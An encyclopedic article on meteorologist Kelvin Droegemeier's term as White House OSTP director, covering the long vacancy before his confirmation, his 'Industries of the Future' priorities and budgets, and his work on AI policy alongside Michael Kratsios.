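# Kelvin Droegemeier at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy: his appointment after a two-year vacancy and his priorities

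## The vacant science adviser's post, the nomination and the reactions

Kelvin Droegemeier is an American meteorologist who directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) in President Donald Trump's first administration. He came from the University of Oklahoma, where he studied severe storms and ran the research office. The Senate confirmed him on 2 January 2019, 712 days after Trump's inauguration. No president had left the post empty for so long since Congress created the office in 1976. As director, Droegemeier promoted technologies that the administration called the "Industries of the Future", including artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum information science. He also worked on research security, which means protecting research from theft and undisclosed foreign ties, and on the wider conditions in which American researchers work. He and Michael Kratsios,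 who had been OSTP's top political appointee while it had no director, both worked on AI policy.

### The office and its titles

Before 1976, presidents took scientific advice from aides and boards that had no basis in law and could be dismissed at will. In 1973 Richard Nixon abolished the White House science office and let his outside advisory committee lapse. His successor, Gerald Ford, chose to rebuild the function by statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP)* (2019), a history for members of Congress, sets out the director's duties under the 1976 act. The director advises the president on scientific questions that bear on the economy, security, health and the environment, and evaluates the federal research effort. The director also helps the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which assembles the president's budget request, to review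 agencies' proposed research spending, but has no direct authority over OMB or any agency. OSTP works mostly by persuading people and bringing them together, so it matters who speaks for the office and at what rank.

Journalists and officials often confuse four titles. The OSTP director, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms, heads the office. "Science adviser" is an informal name for the director and is not a post in the 1976 act. Assistant to the President for Science and Technology is a separate White House rank, which the president can give to the OSTP director, someone else or nobody, without Senate approval. The US Chief Technology Officer (CTO) is a technology policy post within OSTP that dates from the Obama administration. John Holdren, Barack Obama's OSTP director, told Congress in 2014 that the CTO did not report to him.

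Droegemeier was OSTP director but never Assistant to the President. Holdren held both titles, as did the directors under Bill Clinton and George H. W. Bush, but John Marburger, under George W. Bush, was only director. Assistants to the President can advise the president in confidence and tend to see the president more than other White House staff do. Administrations have argued that such close advisers need not testify to Congress, but congressional committees and the only court to address the question directly rejected the argument. The executive orders then in force also made the Assistant, not the OSTP director, responsible for managing the National Science and Technology Council (NSTC), through which agencies coordinate science policy, and for co-chairing the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of experts mostly from outside government.

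OSTP told the Congressional Research Service that Droegemeier did both jobs anyway. He went without the rank and the access that tends to come with it, though how much access he had in practice is hard to establish. In the American Institute of Physics's *Transcript of FYI phone interview with Kelvin Droegemeier on 4/19/2019* (2019), the interviewer asked whether he had briefed Trump directly on science. Droegemeier replied that he had spoken with the president, and that the president took advice from many sources.

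OSTP's own staff helped to blur the distinction between the director and the science adviser. At the time of the Senate hearing, a spokesman told Eos, the magazine of the American Geophysical Union, that the director was "also known as the President's science advisor". Physics Today's *Q&A* (2019) with Droegemeier presented the adviser's title as part of the directorship. The loosest use came in February 2018, when OSTP had no director and Scientific American's *Trump's Science Advisor, Age 31, Has a Political Science Degree* gave the title to Kratsios, who was in charge by default. Whether Trump "had a science adviser" that winter therefore depends on how the term is used.

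### The vacancy

Holdren told CBS News in *Donald Trump's science office is a ghost town*, an autumn 2017 report, that OSTP's leaders had met the incoming team only once, for an hour, a week before the inauguration. Reed Cordish, a real-estate developer, represented the team. Holdren's staff handed over a transition book of more than 100 chapters and heard nothing back. In January 2017, Trump met two possible directors, the physicist William Happer and the computer scientist David Gelernter, both of whom had questioned whether humans were driving climate change. Marshall (2017) reported in *Climate, energy jobs vanish at science office* that by August neither had heard from the White House recently.

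Ted Wackler, a career civil servant who had served under earlier administrations, became acting director. Kratsios, whom the White House had appointed deputy CTO in March 2017, was the office's public face and de facto head. A White House official later described the leadership instead as a "triumvirate" of Kratsios, Wackler and the general counsel, Rachael Leonard.

OSTP had grown to 135 people under Obama, many of them on loan from other agencies. By the end of June 2017, according to Eos, it had 35. The number then rose to 38 on a staff list from the end of July, 45 in the autumn and about 50 in February 2018. Marshall found five of the 20 positions in the energy and environment division still filled, and all four assistant directors who had worked on climate were gone.

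The emptying of the science division caused the biggest dispute. On 30 June 2017, CBS News' *Science division of White House office left empty as last staffers depart* reported that the division's last three employees, all holdovers from the Obama years, had left that week. Nine people had worked there under Obama. The White House press office called the report false, and an official told HuffPost that 12 people were working in the division and that the three had merely reached the end of their contracts. Four weeks later, another official instead told Eos that talk of an empty division was "splitting hairs" because it assumed that the office would keep Holdren's structure. The July staff list shows that all nine members of the old division had left, but not how much of their work other people had taken over.

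Other presidents had also been slow to name a science adviser. George W. Bush took about six months to name Marburger, while Trump took 558 days to name Droegemeier. APLU's *Trump's pick to head White House science office gets good reviews* reported that this was double the longest time any other modern president had taken.

### Did the empty post do harm?

Former science advisers worried about the vacancy mainly because of crises. Neal Lane, who had held the job under Clinton, pointed to the anthrax scare under George W. Bush and to the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Ebola outbreak under Obama. In such a crisis, cabinet secretaries and political aides bring the president conflicting accounts of the facts, and Lane argued that someone the president trusts has to sort them out. Seven Democratic senators made a similar case in a letter to Trump on 16 November 2017, reproduced in *Senator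 Hassan Leads Group of Colleagues in Letter to Trump* (Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, 2017). They wrote that OSTP had lacked key leaders when Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria struck, and that Trump had made decisions on climate, Iran and North Korea without a science adviser. They had also written in April and received no reply.

The senators named no particular decision that had gone wrong because the office had no director. Holdren told Eos that a scientific voice was missing when Trump decided to leave the Paris climate agreement, but he would not say that having one would have changed the result. It is reasonable to argue that the vacancy created a risk, but neither he nor the senators showed that it had caused harm.

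The 2018 budget request is stronger evidence that the vacancy mattered. OSTP normally works with OMB on research spending, but the OSTP post responsible for the research budget was unfilled while officials wrote that year's request, which proposed cutting research and development by 20 percent. Holdren blamed the "crazy cuts" on the breakdown of OSTP's partnership with OMB. Although Happer backed the withdrawal from Paris and saw no hostility to science in Trump, he also thought the White House would submit a better budget with sensible help from OSTP. But Trump himself wanted to spend less, and a director might have argued for different figures and lost. Congress rejected the cuts both that year and the next.

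The White House replied that OSTP had become bloated under Obama and had since "naturally" streamlined. Before Obama, one official said, the office had usually held 50 to 60 policy experts. Agency working groups were still meeting and reports were still coming out. Congressional Research Service figures allow a rough check. Late in the Clinton years, OSTP had about 60 people on loan or on fellowships, roughly two thirds of its staff, which implies a total near 90. Under George W. Bush, it had 30 to 40 such people, about half its staff, which implies a total of 60 to 80. An office of 35 or 45 people was smaller than it had been under either president.

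The two sides were closer on the office's size than they sounded. Holdren told Marshall that 50 or 60 people could carry out OSTP's basic functions as long as the top positions were filled, but could not take on new initiatives. The administration expected to end up with about 60. They disagreed mainly over whether the office needed a senior scientist at its head.

The conservative Heritage Foundation had gone further and questioned the need for the office. Its *Science Policy*, published in 2016 as advice to the next president, called for eliminating OSTP's bureaucracy. In the passage that AIP quoted, its author, James Carafano, argued that specially appointed committees could do anything OSTP did for the president, as they had in the past, and that a president could decline to staff the office until Congress acted. The vacancy was a poor test of this idea because the committees were missing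 too. PCAST, the obvious candidate, had no members throughout those 712 days and still had none in May 2019. Carafano's argument also applies better to advice than to coordination, since a panel of outsiders can write a good report for the president but is poorly placed to make a dozen agencies agree on a common rule.

In the AIP interview of April 2019, Droegemeier defended the office he had inherited. He said people had asked in 2017 whether the lights were on at OSTP, and they were "very much on". While preparing for his Senate hearing, he had found 80 or more projects under way, from space weather to opioids. He put the staff at 65 to 70, though OSTP's own count eleven days later was 58. He also discussed research security, which every university president he had met listed among their highest concerns, and conceded that OSTP had "not really been active in this arena" because it had lacked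 a director.

A new director has some interest in showing that directors matter. Still, the remark weakens the case Droegemeier had just made, and it fits what a former member of the science division had told Eos two years earlier. Staff had been told to keep everything going as it was until a director arrived to set priorities, and they were "just trying to keep the trains running". Both of Droegemeier's statements can be true. Existing projects continued, and new work started where someone senior in the office wanted it, as on AI and quantum technology, where Kratsios's side of OSTP was busy by 2018. Research security was new, contentious and spread across many agencies, and it had no such sponsor. Agencies and universities therefore dealt with it separately, while the one White House office whose job was to bring them together stayed out, which Droegemeier himself attributed to the lack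 of a director.

### The nominee

Nobody outside the White House could say for certain why the search took so long. Lane suspected that planning before the election had been poor and that the post was later given low priority. Happer guessed that the president felt he did not need anyone the Senate would confirm. Holdren, though a critic of the vacancy, said he would probably rather see the post stay empty than go to a firm climate sceptic, but called it "a close call".

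Trump announced Droegemeier as his choice on 1 August 2018, and neither party had much reason to oppose him. Droegemeier was born in Kansas and saw his first tornado up close at 19, in the Texas panhandle. He took a doctorate in atmospheric science at the University of Illinois in 1985 and returned to Oklahoma to teach. As Ambrose, Thomas and Wolfe (2018) recount in *Policy-fluent meteorologist is Trump's nominee to lead OSTP*, he was among the first to build complex computer simulations of severe thunderstorms, and in 1989 he helped found a storm-prediction centre with money from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. He became the University of Oklahoma's vice president for research in 2009 and the state's secretary of science and technology in 2017.

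His national experience came mostly from the National Science Board, which governs NSF. George W. Bush nominated him to it in 2004 and Obama nominated him for a second term in 2011. The Senate approved him by voice vote both times, and he was vice chair from 2012 to 2016. He also testified regularly in Congress. In 2017 he warned a House subcommittee that Trump's proposal to cap what the National Institutes of Health pays universities towards research overheads could greatly reduce the role of hundreds of universities in research.

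Scientific bodies were relieved by the nomination. NSF's director, France Córdova, called Droegemeier a thoughtful advocate for all of science, and the chair of the National Science Board called him "an exceptional choice". The American Geophysical Union, which had gathered more than 10,000 signatures asking Trump to appoint an adviser, praised him, as did the American Educational Research Association. Lane called his credentials "impeccable". Much of the doubt concerned Trump. Ambrose and colleagues observed that Trump did not typically engage with the details of policy, and that Droegemeier's place in the wider White House organization might therefore matter more than the title of adviser.

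### The hearing of 23 August 2018

The Senate Commerce Committee received Droegemeier warmly. John Thune, the Republican chairman, called him "eminently well qualified". Bill Nelson, the senior Democrat, cited a letter of support from Lane and Norman Augustine, a former chief executive of Lockheed Martin. In his *Opening Statement for the Record of Dr. Kelvin K. Droegemeier* (2018), he promised to work on a coordinated portfolio of federal research, on education for a capable and diverse workforce, and on partnerships that move results out of the laboratory faster. He named needless regulation of researchers and competition, above all from China, as two threats to American science.

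A good part of the questioning was about China. Droegemeier said that China had a "well-known history of stealing intellectual property", that the FBI had briefed him on the subject at Oklahoma, and that he had seen such theft happen (Ambrose, 2018, *OSTP Director Nominee Kelvin Droegemeier Receives Bipartisan Backing at Senate Hearing*). He added that foreign researchers had long been important to American science and that research was not a zero-sum game.

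Several senators asked how he would protect science from political interference. Droegemeier answered that scientists must work free of it and that his own task would be to see that unbiased results reached the president. He told Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, that he would protect federal climate scientists from punishment for their views. These promises covered the evidence officials would have when they made decisions, but not whether they would act on it. Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut told Eos that the administration's "anti-science attitude" would be the nominee's biggest challenge and that he wanted more forceful answers.

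Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, asked whether only one view on climate was permissible. Droegemeier replied that science rarely gives immutable answers, recalled that physicists had once thought they understood the atom, and said everyone should have a place in the discussion. Cruz then cited satellite data that he said showed no significant warming over 18 years. Droegemeier said he knew some of the studies but did not study climate himself. He did not mention that those studies diverge from mainstream climate science, as Marshall and Sobczyk (2018) noted in *5 hot topics hit White House science picks at hearing*.

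Michael Mann, a climate scientist at Pennsylvania State University, welcomed the nomination at first, but after the hearing he asked why Droegemeier had dwelt on the uncertainty of climate models and left out the severity of the risks. Mann said weather and climate researchers were already working together, which was the nominee's one proposal. Andrew Dessler of Texas A&M University, quoted in Akst's *Trump's Pick for Science Advisor Dodges Climate Change Question*, was disappointed but not surprised. He said the administration wanted someone who would "toe the line". Lane was less critical, saying Droegemeier was as close to climate science as any candidate could be in the political situation of the time.

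The critics were right that Droegemeier had been evasive. He was well able to answer Cruz, since he is a modeller of the atmosphere and had told a House committee in 2013 that weather and climate were inseparable parts of one system. In July 2019, with the job secure, he told House appropriators that the warming of the past century was "predominantly" due to humans, as Behrens (2019) reported in *Appropriators Query OSTP Head on Pressing Science Policy Concerns*, so his earlier answers should not be read as disbelief. His vagueness in 2018 left senators with opposing views on climate optimistic about him. James Inhofe, an Oklahoma Republican who had called global warming a hoax, was confident that Droegemeier would not use the office "for political purposes" as Obama's team had, while Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, hoped that he would shape policies to limit the costs of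 climate change.

### Confirmation

The committee approved Droegemeier on 5 September, by voice vote and without opposition. KGOU (2018), an Oklahoma public radio station, had predicted an easy confirmation, but the full Senate did not vote for almost four months. Behrens (2019), in *Senate Confirms OSTP Director, Several Other Science Nominations Expire*, found no open opposition to the nomination in Congress and no stated reason for the wait. Several nominees for senior Department of Energy posts had also cleared committee with little or no resistance, but the Senate never voted on them and their nominations lapsed. The Senate confirmed Droegemeier on 2 January 2019, the last full day of that Congress, in a large batch of voice votes. He was the first non-physicist to lead the office, according to Scientific American's *Donald Trump Finally Has a White House Science Adviser*.

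Rush Holt, who led the American Association for the Advancement of Science, praised Droegemeier's record and hoped the administration would quickly involve him in its decisions. Jacob Carter, a former OSTP employee at the Union of Concerned Scientists, said in Sloat's *Kelvin Droegemeier* that his organisation would watch whether anyone in the White House listened to the new director.

Part of the federal government was shut down at the time by a 35-day budget dispute, which also affected OSTP. Droegemeier still reported for work in January, during the shutdown, according to Government Executive's *Trump Science Adviser Stresses the Benefits of Private Research Funding* (2019). Vice President Mike Pence swore him in on 11 February, four days before his first public speech as director. The next budget request was nearly finished by then, and Thomas (2019), in *Droegemeier Outlines Agenda in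 First Speech as OSTP Director*, judged that he had come too late to influence it much.

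## What Droegemeier meant by "Industries of the Future"

Droegemeier gave his first public speech as director in Washington on 15 February 2019, when the American Association for the Advancement of Science held its annual meeting there. He called the decades since the Second World War America's "first great bold era" of science and technology, when research funding and universities grew enormously, and said a "second bold era" would follow. Thomas reported that Droegemeier based this second era on three "pillars": a long-term view of all American research, closer partnerships between government, industry, universities and nonprofits, and safer and less burdensome conditions for researchers.

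The long-term view would start with a national assessment of public and private research. Droegemeier compared it to a weather forecast, which begins with the present state of the atmosphere. In the speech he wanted an assessment every four years, but in April he told AIP that every seven was more likely, and in May he told Physics Today that it might be every seven to ten. The assessment would combine the National Science Board's existing statistics with information from companies and nonprofits, and review decisions that had turned out badly. Officials could then plan 20 or 30 years ahead instead of only for the next budget.

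To encourage partnerships, Droegemeier proposed "alpha institutes", where leading researchers from different sectors would work on problems such as disease, climate change and space exploration. Universities would house the institutes, and industry and nonprofits would pay most of the cost. He hoped to revive the open-ended research that large companies had once done in their own laboratories.

The speech had a mixed reception. Speakers at the meeting usually take questions, but the audience had no chance to question Droegemeier, according to Chemistry World's *White House science adviser's first speech leaves scientists with questions*. He avoided Trump's views on climate change and the proposed cuts to research, although Holt had raised climate and funding while introducing him. McCall (2019), in *White House Science Advisor Uses First Speech As An Opportunity*, quoted Andrew Rosenberg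 of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who was pleased to see a well-qualified scientist in the post but thought there "really wasn't very much in the speech". The proposals for the assessment and the institutes were concrete enough, though the institutes depended mainly on funding from others.

### Five fields without a definition

Droegemeier also spoke about AI, advanced manufacturing and quantum information science, three of the administration's five Industries of the Future. The others were 5G and biotechnology. AI covers machines that learn from experience and do tasks that used to need human reasoning. Quantum information science uses the physics of very small things to build new kinds of computers, networks and sensors. 5G is the fifth generation of mobile networks, which carries far more data than 4G. The White House often added "advanced communications" to cover later technologies.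 Advanced manufacturing includes 3D printing, industrial robots and factories with networked machines. Biotechnology uses living cells and organisms to make products such as hardier crops and cancer treatments that use a patient's own immune cells.

The list changed over time. In an early fact sheet, the White House named four technologies and left out biotechnology. In August 2019, Droegemeier and Russell Vought, the acting head of OMB, sent agencies a memo on research priorities, *Fiscal Year 2021 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Droegemeier, 2019). It put biotechnology under health but included self-driving vehicles and supersonic aircraft among the Industries of the Future. A year later, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2022 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities* (Vought and Droegemeier, 2020) counted biotechnology as one of the five industries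 and moved the vehicles and aircraft to a category of "related" technology.

In 2022, under President Joe Biden, OSTP told Congress that "Industries of the Future" had no standard definition and that people had mostly used the term for a list of emerging technologies. OSTP proposed defining it as advanced industries that depend on research, need investment in it to grow, and will greatly benefit the economy and national security. It found that all 13 candidates it considered, including batteries, clean technology and semiconductors, met this definition, which makes the definition little use for deciding what to fund first. The Trump administration's choice of borderline industries was arbitrary, but its list was short enough to set priorities.

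### The "thematic portfolio" and the AI count

In the same speech, Droegemeier asked officials to think about research in "thematic portfolios", meaning everything the country does on a subject, whichever agency pays for it and whatever the discipline. His example was AI, which people study in computer science, applied mathematics, industrial engineering, psychology and ethics. Droegemeier said this spread across fields made it difficult to answer basic questions, such as how much money went to AI or how many students and researchers worked on it. He argued that with a fuller picture, agencies could avoid needless duplication and pool their resources, as he had tried to do in Oklahoma, which had less money than other states.

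The government already had programmes of this kind. The National Nanotechnology Initiative and the US Global Change Research Program both coordinate research across agencies, and Droegemeier told AIP that they were good examples of portfolios. He also wanted to include companies and nonprofits, but he did not want to restructure the federal budget.

Within a year the administration had partly answered his question about AI. Kratsios (2020), in *Industries of the Future*, told the Senate that the first agency-by-agency count of non-defence AI research came to nearly $1 billion in the fiscal 2020 budget request. The count was part of the American AI Initiative, which Trump had launched four days before Droegemeier's speech, so the speech probably did not prompt it. The count was also much narrower than a portfolio in Droegemeier's sense, because it excluded private spending and military research,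 where one campaign at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was worth $2 billion. Biotechnology had no such count even in 2022, when OSTP could say only that agencies spent billions of dollars a year on relevant biology.

### The case for the priority

Droegemeier and his colleagues argued that these five fields would determine which countries led the world economically and militarily. At a hearing in February 2020, transcribed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Review of the Administration’s Federal Research and Development Budget Proposal* (2021), he singled out AI and quantum science because they affect nearly every other field.

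Few people disputed that the five fields were important. Research Professional News' *President’s favoured technologies spared in plans to cut federal R&D spending* reports that Córdova, the NSF director, called the focus on them "critical" to economic and national security, but added that basic research would be instrumental in transformative technologies nobody yet knew about. That is a good reason to oppose the administration's proposal to pay for the five fields by cutting everything else, but a weaker reason to oppose favouring them when budgets are growing.

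Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Texas Democrat who chaired the House committee, asked why the same budget cut the programmes that would train people for these industries. One group of NSF education programmes stood to lose 36 percent. Droegemeier replied that the government had some 160 education programmes in science and technology, costing about $2.9 billion a year, and that they would achieve more if agencies coordinated them. He did not show that coordination, even if it helped, could make up for cuts of that size.

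The administration's case also rested on competition with China, which Droegemeier said planned decades ahead while Americans planned for the next budget. When Physics Today's interviewer objected that China's government can tell everyone what to do, Droegemeier agreed and said he would take American freedom over China's system "any day". The interviewer pointed out that he had brought up China as a model, and Droegemeier conceded this and moved on to the need to protect American research. A better answer would have been that a country can take stock of its research and look 20 years ahead without telling people what to do.

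Members of both parties wanted to roughly double research budgets over about ten years. At the hearing, Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who had spent 23 years at a national physics laboratory, said he had heard that agencies were planning only for cuts or, at best, flat budgets. He was concerned that they would not have enough good projects ready if Congress did provide the money. Droegemeier said that agencies knew Congress might give them more than the president requested and planned for it, though not for a doubling. Still, the administration proposed deep cuts every year, which made its 20-year outlook hard to take seriously.

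Droegemeier made a financial argument for partnerships, that the government could do more by working with companies, universities and foundations than by spending alone. He told the committee that Americans had spent about $580 billion on research and development in 2018. The federal request for 2021 was $142.2 billion, about a quarter of that. But he told earth scientists in December 2019 that "people don't know how to partner effectively" (Kornecki, 2019, *OSTP Values with Dr. Droegemeier*).

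Rosenberg had already objected to this part of the argument after the February speech. Companies mostly pay to turn basic findings into products, and they want to keep the results to themselves, so Rosenberg thought it "dangerous" to treat their money as a replacement for government funding. Droegemeier agreed that federal money belonged in early-stage research. But he relied on private money in the way Rosenberg had feared when Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, asked him about a proposed 40 percent cut to research at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). He defended the cut by saying that a smaller budget did not mean less science, because private partners were contributing research ships and other resources.

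### The memos and the 2021 budget

Vought and Droegemeier's 2019 memo listed the Industries of the Future second among five priorities, after security. In 2020 they put public health first because of the pandemic, but still called the Industries of the Future the administration's "top R&D priority" and repeated Trump's commitment to double non-defence spending on AI and quantum science by fiscal 2022. AIP reported at the time that many of the 2019 priorities restated or elaborated on those of 2018, when OSTP had no director.

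Trump's fiscal 2021 budget request, published in February 2020, sought money for the two favoured fields but largely repeated his earlier cuts to other civilian research, as Thomas, Ambrose and Schwarber (2020) reported in *Trump Seeks Familiar Science Cuts, Favors 'Future' Industries*. The AI figures below come from the White House's *President Trump’s FY 2021 Budget Commits to Double Investments in Key Industries*, the quantum figures from a White House (2020) fact sheet, and the agency totals from Research!America's *Trump’s new budget cuts all but a favored few science programs*.

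| | Fiscal 2020 budget | 2021 request | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at NSF | about $490 million | over $830 million | over +70% |
| Quantum science at NSF | about $105 million | over $210 million | doubled |
| AI at the Energy Department's Office of Science | $71 million | $125 million | +76% |
| NSF, total | $8.28 billion | $7.74 billion | −6.5% |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH), total | $41.68 billion | $38.69 billion | −7.2% |
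| Office of Science, total | $7.00 billion | $5.84 billion | −16.6% |

On these figures, AI and quantum science at NSF would have gained about $450 million while NSF as a whole lost $540 million, so the rest of its work would have lost roughly $1 billion. Computing researchers stood to gain more than most from the request, but their association complained that the wider cuts "take much of the luster away" from the AI and quantum announcements (Computing Research Association's *President’s Budget Proposes Big Cuts to R&D, but Big Boost to AI/Quantum* (2020)). Droegemeier told the House committee that the request was 6 percent higher than the year before, but he was comparing it with Trump's previous request. Johnson compared it with what Congress had provided and called it a 9 percent cut.

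Congress rejected the cuts. In December 2020 it gave NSF about $8.5 billion, NIH $42.9 billion and the Office of Science just over $7.0 billion, all slightly more than the year before.

Funding for AI and quantum research also grew, though AI fell well short of doubling. OSTP later put non-defence AI research at $1.12 billion in 2019 and an estimated $1.54 billion in 2021. Biden requested $1.67 billion for 2022, the year of Trump's deadline, about 50 percent more than in 2019. Quantum science came much closer to doubling, rising from $449 million in 2019 to a requested $877 million in 2022.

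### 5G and the weather satellites

Weather satellites measure water vapour by detecting the faint microwaves it emits at around 23.8 gigahertz. In spring 2019 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates commercial use of the airwaves, auctioned 5G licences in a band just above 24 gigahertz. If 5G signals leak into the lower band, they can drown out or distort the satellites' readings and make forecasts worse. The heads of NASA and the Commerce Department, which oversees NOAA, wrote to the FCC with their concerns. A lot of money was also at stake. Kratsios told the Senate that bids in three auctions of high-frequency bands, including this one, had reached close to $10 billion.

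The dispute was awkward for Droegemeier because 5G was one of the Industries of the Future and forecasting was his own field. In April 2019 he told AIP that 5G and forecasting were "two competing national needs" and that he was confident officials would find a solution to suit both. When Physics Today asked for his view as a meteorologist a month later, he said that losing all or a very large part of the satellite data would have a "profound impact" on forecasting, but that he did not expect this to happen. He gave no figure for how much interference forecasters could tolerate, which was the practical question.

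At the World Radiocommunication Conference in November 2019, governments agreed on a limit for stray emissions from 5G base stations, with a tighter one for stations that enter service after 1 September 2027. The tighter limit is about 80 times stricter than the FCC's original rule, but still allows about 40 times as much stray power as the World Meteorological Organization had wanted.

At the February 2020 hearing, Droegemeier said that Larry Kudlow, Trump's chief economic adviser, had led the discussions within the administration and that OSTP had taken part. There were still too few 5G networks for extensive testing, so officials had relied on theory and assumptions. He thought they had made a good decision and had left enough "wiggle room" to deal with problems later. He acknowledged that nobody could change the satellites already in orbit, so any remedy would have to come from the 5G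 networks, and it would get more expensive as companies installed more equipment. The 2019 agreement makes such a remedy harder, because stations in service by September 2027 can continue to follow the looser limit.

In their 2020 memo listing the administration's priorities, Vought and Droegemeier asked agencies to support both 5G and world-leading weather services, but did not say which should take precedence when the two conflict.

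### PCAST's plan and what became of it

PCAST met again in late 2019, and Droegemeier asked it for a plan for the Industries of the Future. The council approved its recommendations on 30 June 2020. It wanted annual funding for non-defence AI research to grow from about $1 billion to $10 billion by 2030, according to Lewis-Burke Associates' *PCAST Issues Recommendations to Grow Research and Workforce Opportunities* (2020). It also proposed spending $1 billion over five years to put at least one AI institute in every state, and another $500 million on quantum computers for researchers at universities and national laboratories. To find workers for these industries, it suggested 50 grants of up to $1 million for local boards to help people without technical backgrounds retrain. PCAST thought it critical to keep attracting talented people from abroad, but proposed no specific ways to do so, as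 Schwarber (2020) noted in *PCAST Delivers Roadmap to Spur 'Industries of the Future'*.

The council also developed Droegemeier's alpha institutes into "Industries of the Future Institutes", each with several hundred to a few thousand researchers. The Energy Department would oversee them, starting with one that applied AI to manufacturing and another that applied it to biotechnology. The administration had less than seven months left when Droegemeier promised that the report would not "sit on a shelf" and said that many of the recommendations were already under consideration for the next budget request.

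In January 2021 the Industries of the Future Act became law as part of the annual defence bill. It required OSTP to define the term, count current spending, and plan how to double AI and quantum research by 2022 and spend $10 billion a year on all the industries by 2025. In 2022 OSTP replied that spending already exceeded $10 billion. Because there was no agreed definition, OSTP could reach that total by including all federal research on computing, networking and nanotechnology, and it acknowledged that it had counted some projects more than once.

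Several of the ideas outlasted the term "Industries of the Future," although no administration has built the Industries of the Future Institutes. By 2022 the government had launched 18 AI institutes, well short of one per state, and Congress had funded a new NSF directorate to help turn research into products. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 also required OSTP to review American science and technology every four years, much as Droegemeier had proposed in his first speech.

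When Trump returned to office in 2025, Vought went back to OMB and Kratsios became director of OSTP. In their research priorities memo that September, they again put AI and quantum science at the top, and they listed advanced communications and manufacturing under the same heading. Trump's budget request for fiscal 2026 was a more extreme version of his request for 2021. He asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half while largely sparing AI and quantum research. Congress rejected most of that cut early in 2026.

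The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, was also a close successor to PCAST's 2020 report. PCAST had wanted scientists to use AI to search existing research, run simulations and design experiments. For the mission, the Energy Department set out to build a system for this with its supercomputers and scientific data. The department put Darío Gil in charge. He had chaired one of the three PCAST subcommittees behind the report.

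## Who led on AI policy: Droegemeier and Michael Kratsios

Droegemeier held the senior post at the Office of Science and Technology Policy from January 2019, but Kratsios appears to have done most of the drafting and running of AI policy, both before Droegemeier arrived and for a year and a half afterward. Both men spoke for the policy in public, but Kratsios went into more detail, especially on regulation.

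Kratsios was not a scientist. He had studied politics at Princeton and worked as chief of staff to the investor Peter Thiel before he joined the White House, according to Physics World's *Trump nominates AI experts for key science positions*.

### The work Droegemeier inherited

OSTP had no director when it held a White House summit on AI on 10 May 2018. More than 100 people attended from government, universities and companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Kratsios, then deputy CTO, announced a new Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, as Vanian reported in *White House to Create Artificial Intelligence Task Force* (2018). He also told attendees that the administration did not plan to regulate AI heavily, according to Digital Watch's *US White House creates Select Committee to advance R&D in AI*.

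The committee brought together the heads of the main agencies that fund AI research. Under its charter from the National Science and Technology Council, it advised the White House on research priorities and on sharing federal data and computing power with outside researchers. OSTP, NSF and DARPA co-chaired it. The charter did not specify which official should represent OSTP, but in November 2018 Kratsios did, alongside Córdova of NSF and Steven Walker of DARPA, according to OSTP's *NSTC Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence November 2018 Update* (2018).

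By then the committee was revising the national plan for AI research that the Obama administration had published in 2016. In September it had asked for public comments on the research plan only, and it received nearly 50. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, had wanted a broader consultation. Two days before Droegemeier's Senate hearing, EPIC (2018) wrote that it took no position on the nominee but thought it vital for OSTP to consult the public on the future of AI.

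### The American AI Initiative

Trump launched the American AI Initiative on 11 February 2019, the day Pence swore Droegemeier in. In the White House's *Executive Order on Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Trump told agencies to treat AI as a research priority and to give AI researchers better access to federal data and computing power. He also told them to train workers, help set technical standards, and lower barriers to the use of AI while protecting privacy and civil liberties. The government would also open foreign markets to American AI companies and keep critical technology away from rival countries. The order provided no new money, so agencies had to fund the work from their own budgets.

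The order does not name its drafters, but Kratsios and his staff probably did most of the preparation. Droegemeier had been at work for only a few weeks, and research priorities, federal data and computing, and training had all been on the Select Committee's agenda the previous November. Droegemeier may have commented on late drafts.

Trump put the Select Committee in charge of coordinating the initiative, and its co-chairs decided which agencies had to carry it out. Droegemeier, as OSTP director, and the head of OMB both received the agencies' AI spending plans. Droegemeier also had to help OMB write guidance on regulating AI and help the national security adviser plan how to protect American AI from foreign rivals, but he was not in charge of either effort.

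Kratsios later told Statecraft (2025), a newsletter about how government works, that science and technology policy in Trump's first term was "exclusively at our office", which exaggerates OSTP's role in AI. He was contrasting this with the Biden White House, where the National Security Council took over some technology policy.

### Rank and daily work

Within OSTP, Droegemeier outranked Kratsios. In April 2019 he told AIP that the office had three divisions: science, technology, and national security and international affairs. Trump had just nominated Kratsios as associate director for technology. The Senate confirmed him that August, and he served as US CTO. Holdren had said that the CTO did not report to him, but in the structure Droegemeier described, Kratsios ranked below the director. Droegemeier also ran the NSTC, to which the Select Committee belonged.

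The difference in rank between the two men was less clear in the wider White House. Kratsios was already Deputy Assistant to the President for Technology Policy, one step below Assistant to the President, a rank Droegemeier lacked. Kratsios's division was also the only one for which Droegemeier wanted a Senate-confirmed head. Droegemeier said the confirmation process was too long to start for the other two divisions with 18 to 20 months left in the term.

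The best evidence of who ran AI policy day to day is the covering letter to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2019), which Kratsios alone signed. The plan came out in June 2019, five months after Droegemeier's confirmation. It kept all seven strategies from the 2016 version and added an eighth, on partnerships between government, companies, universities and allies. The committee added this strategy because of public comments received before Droegemeier took office, so it is poor evidence of his influence, even though partnerships were one of his favourite subjects.

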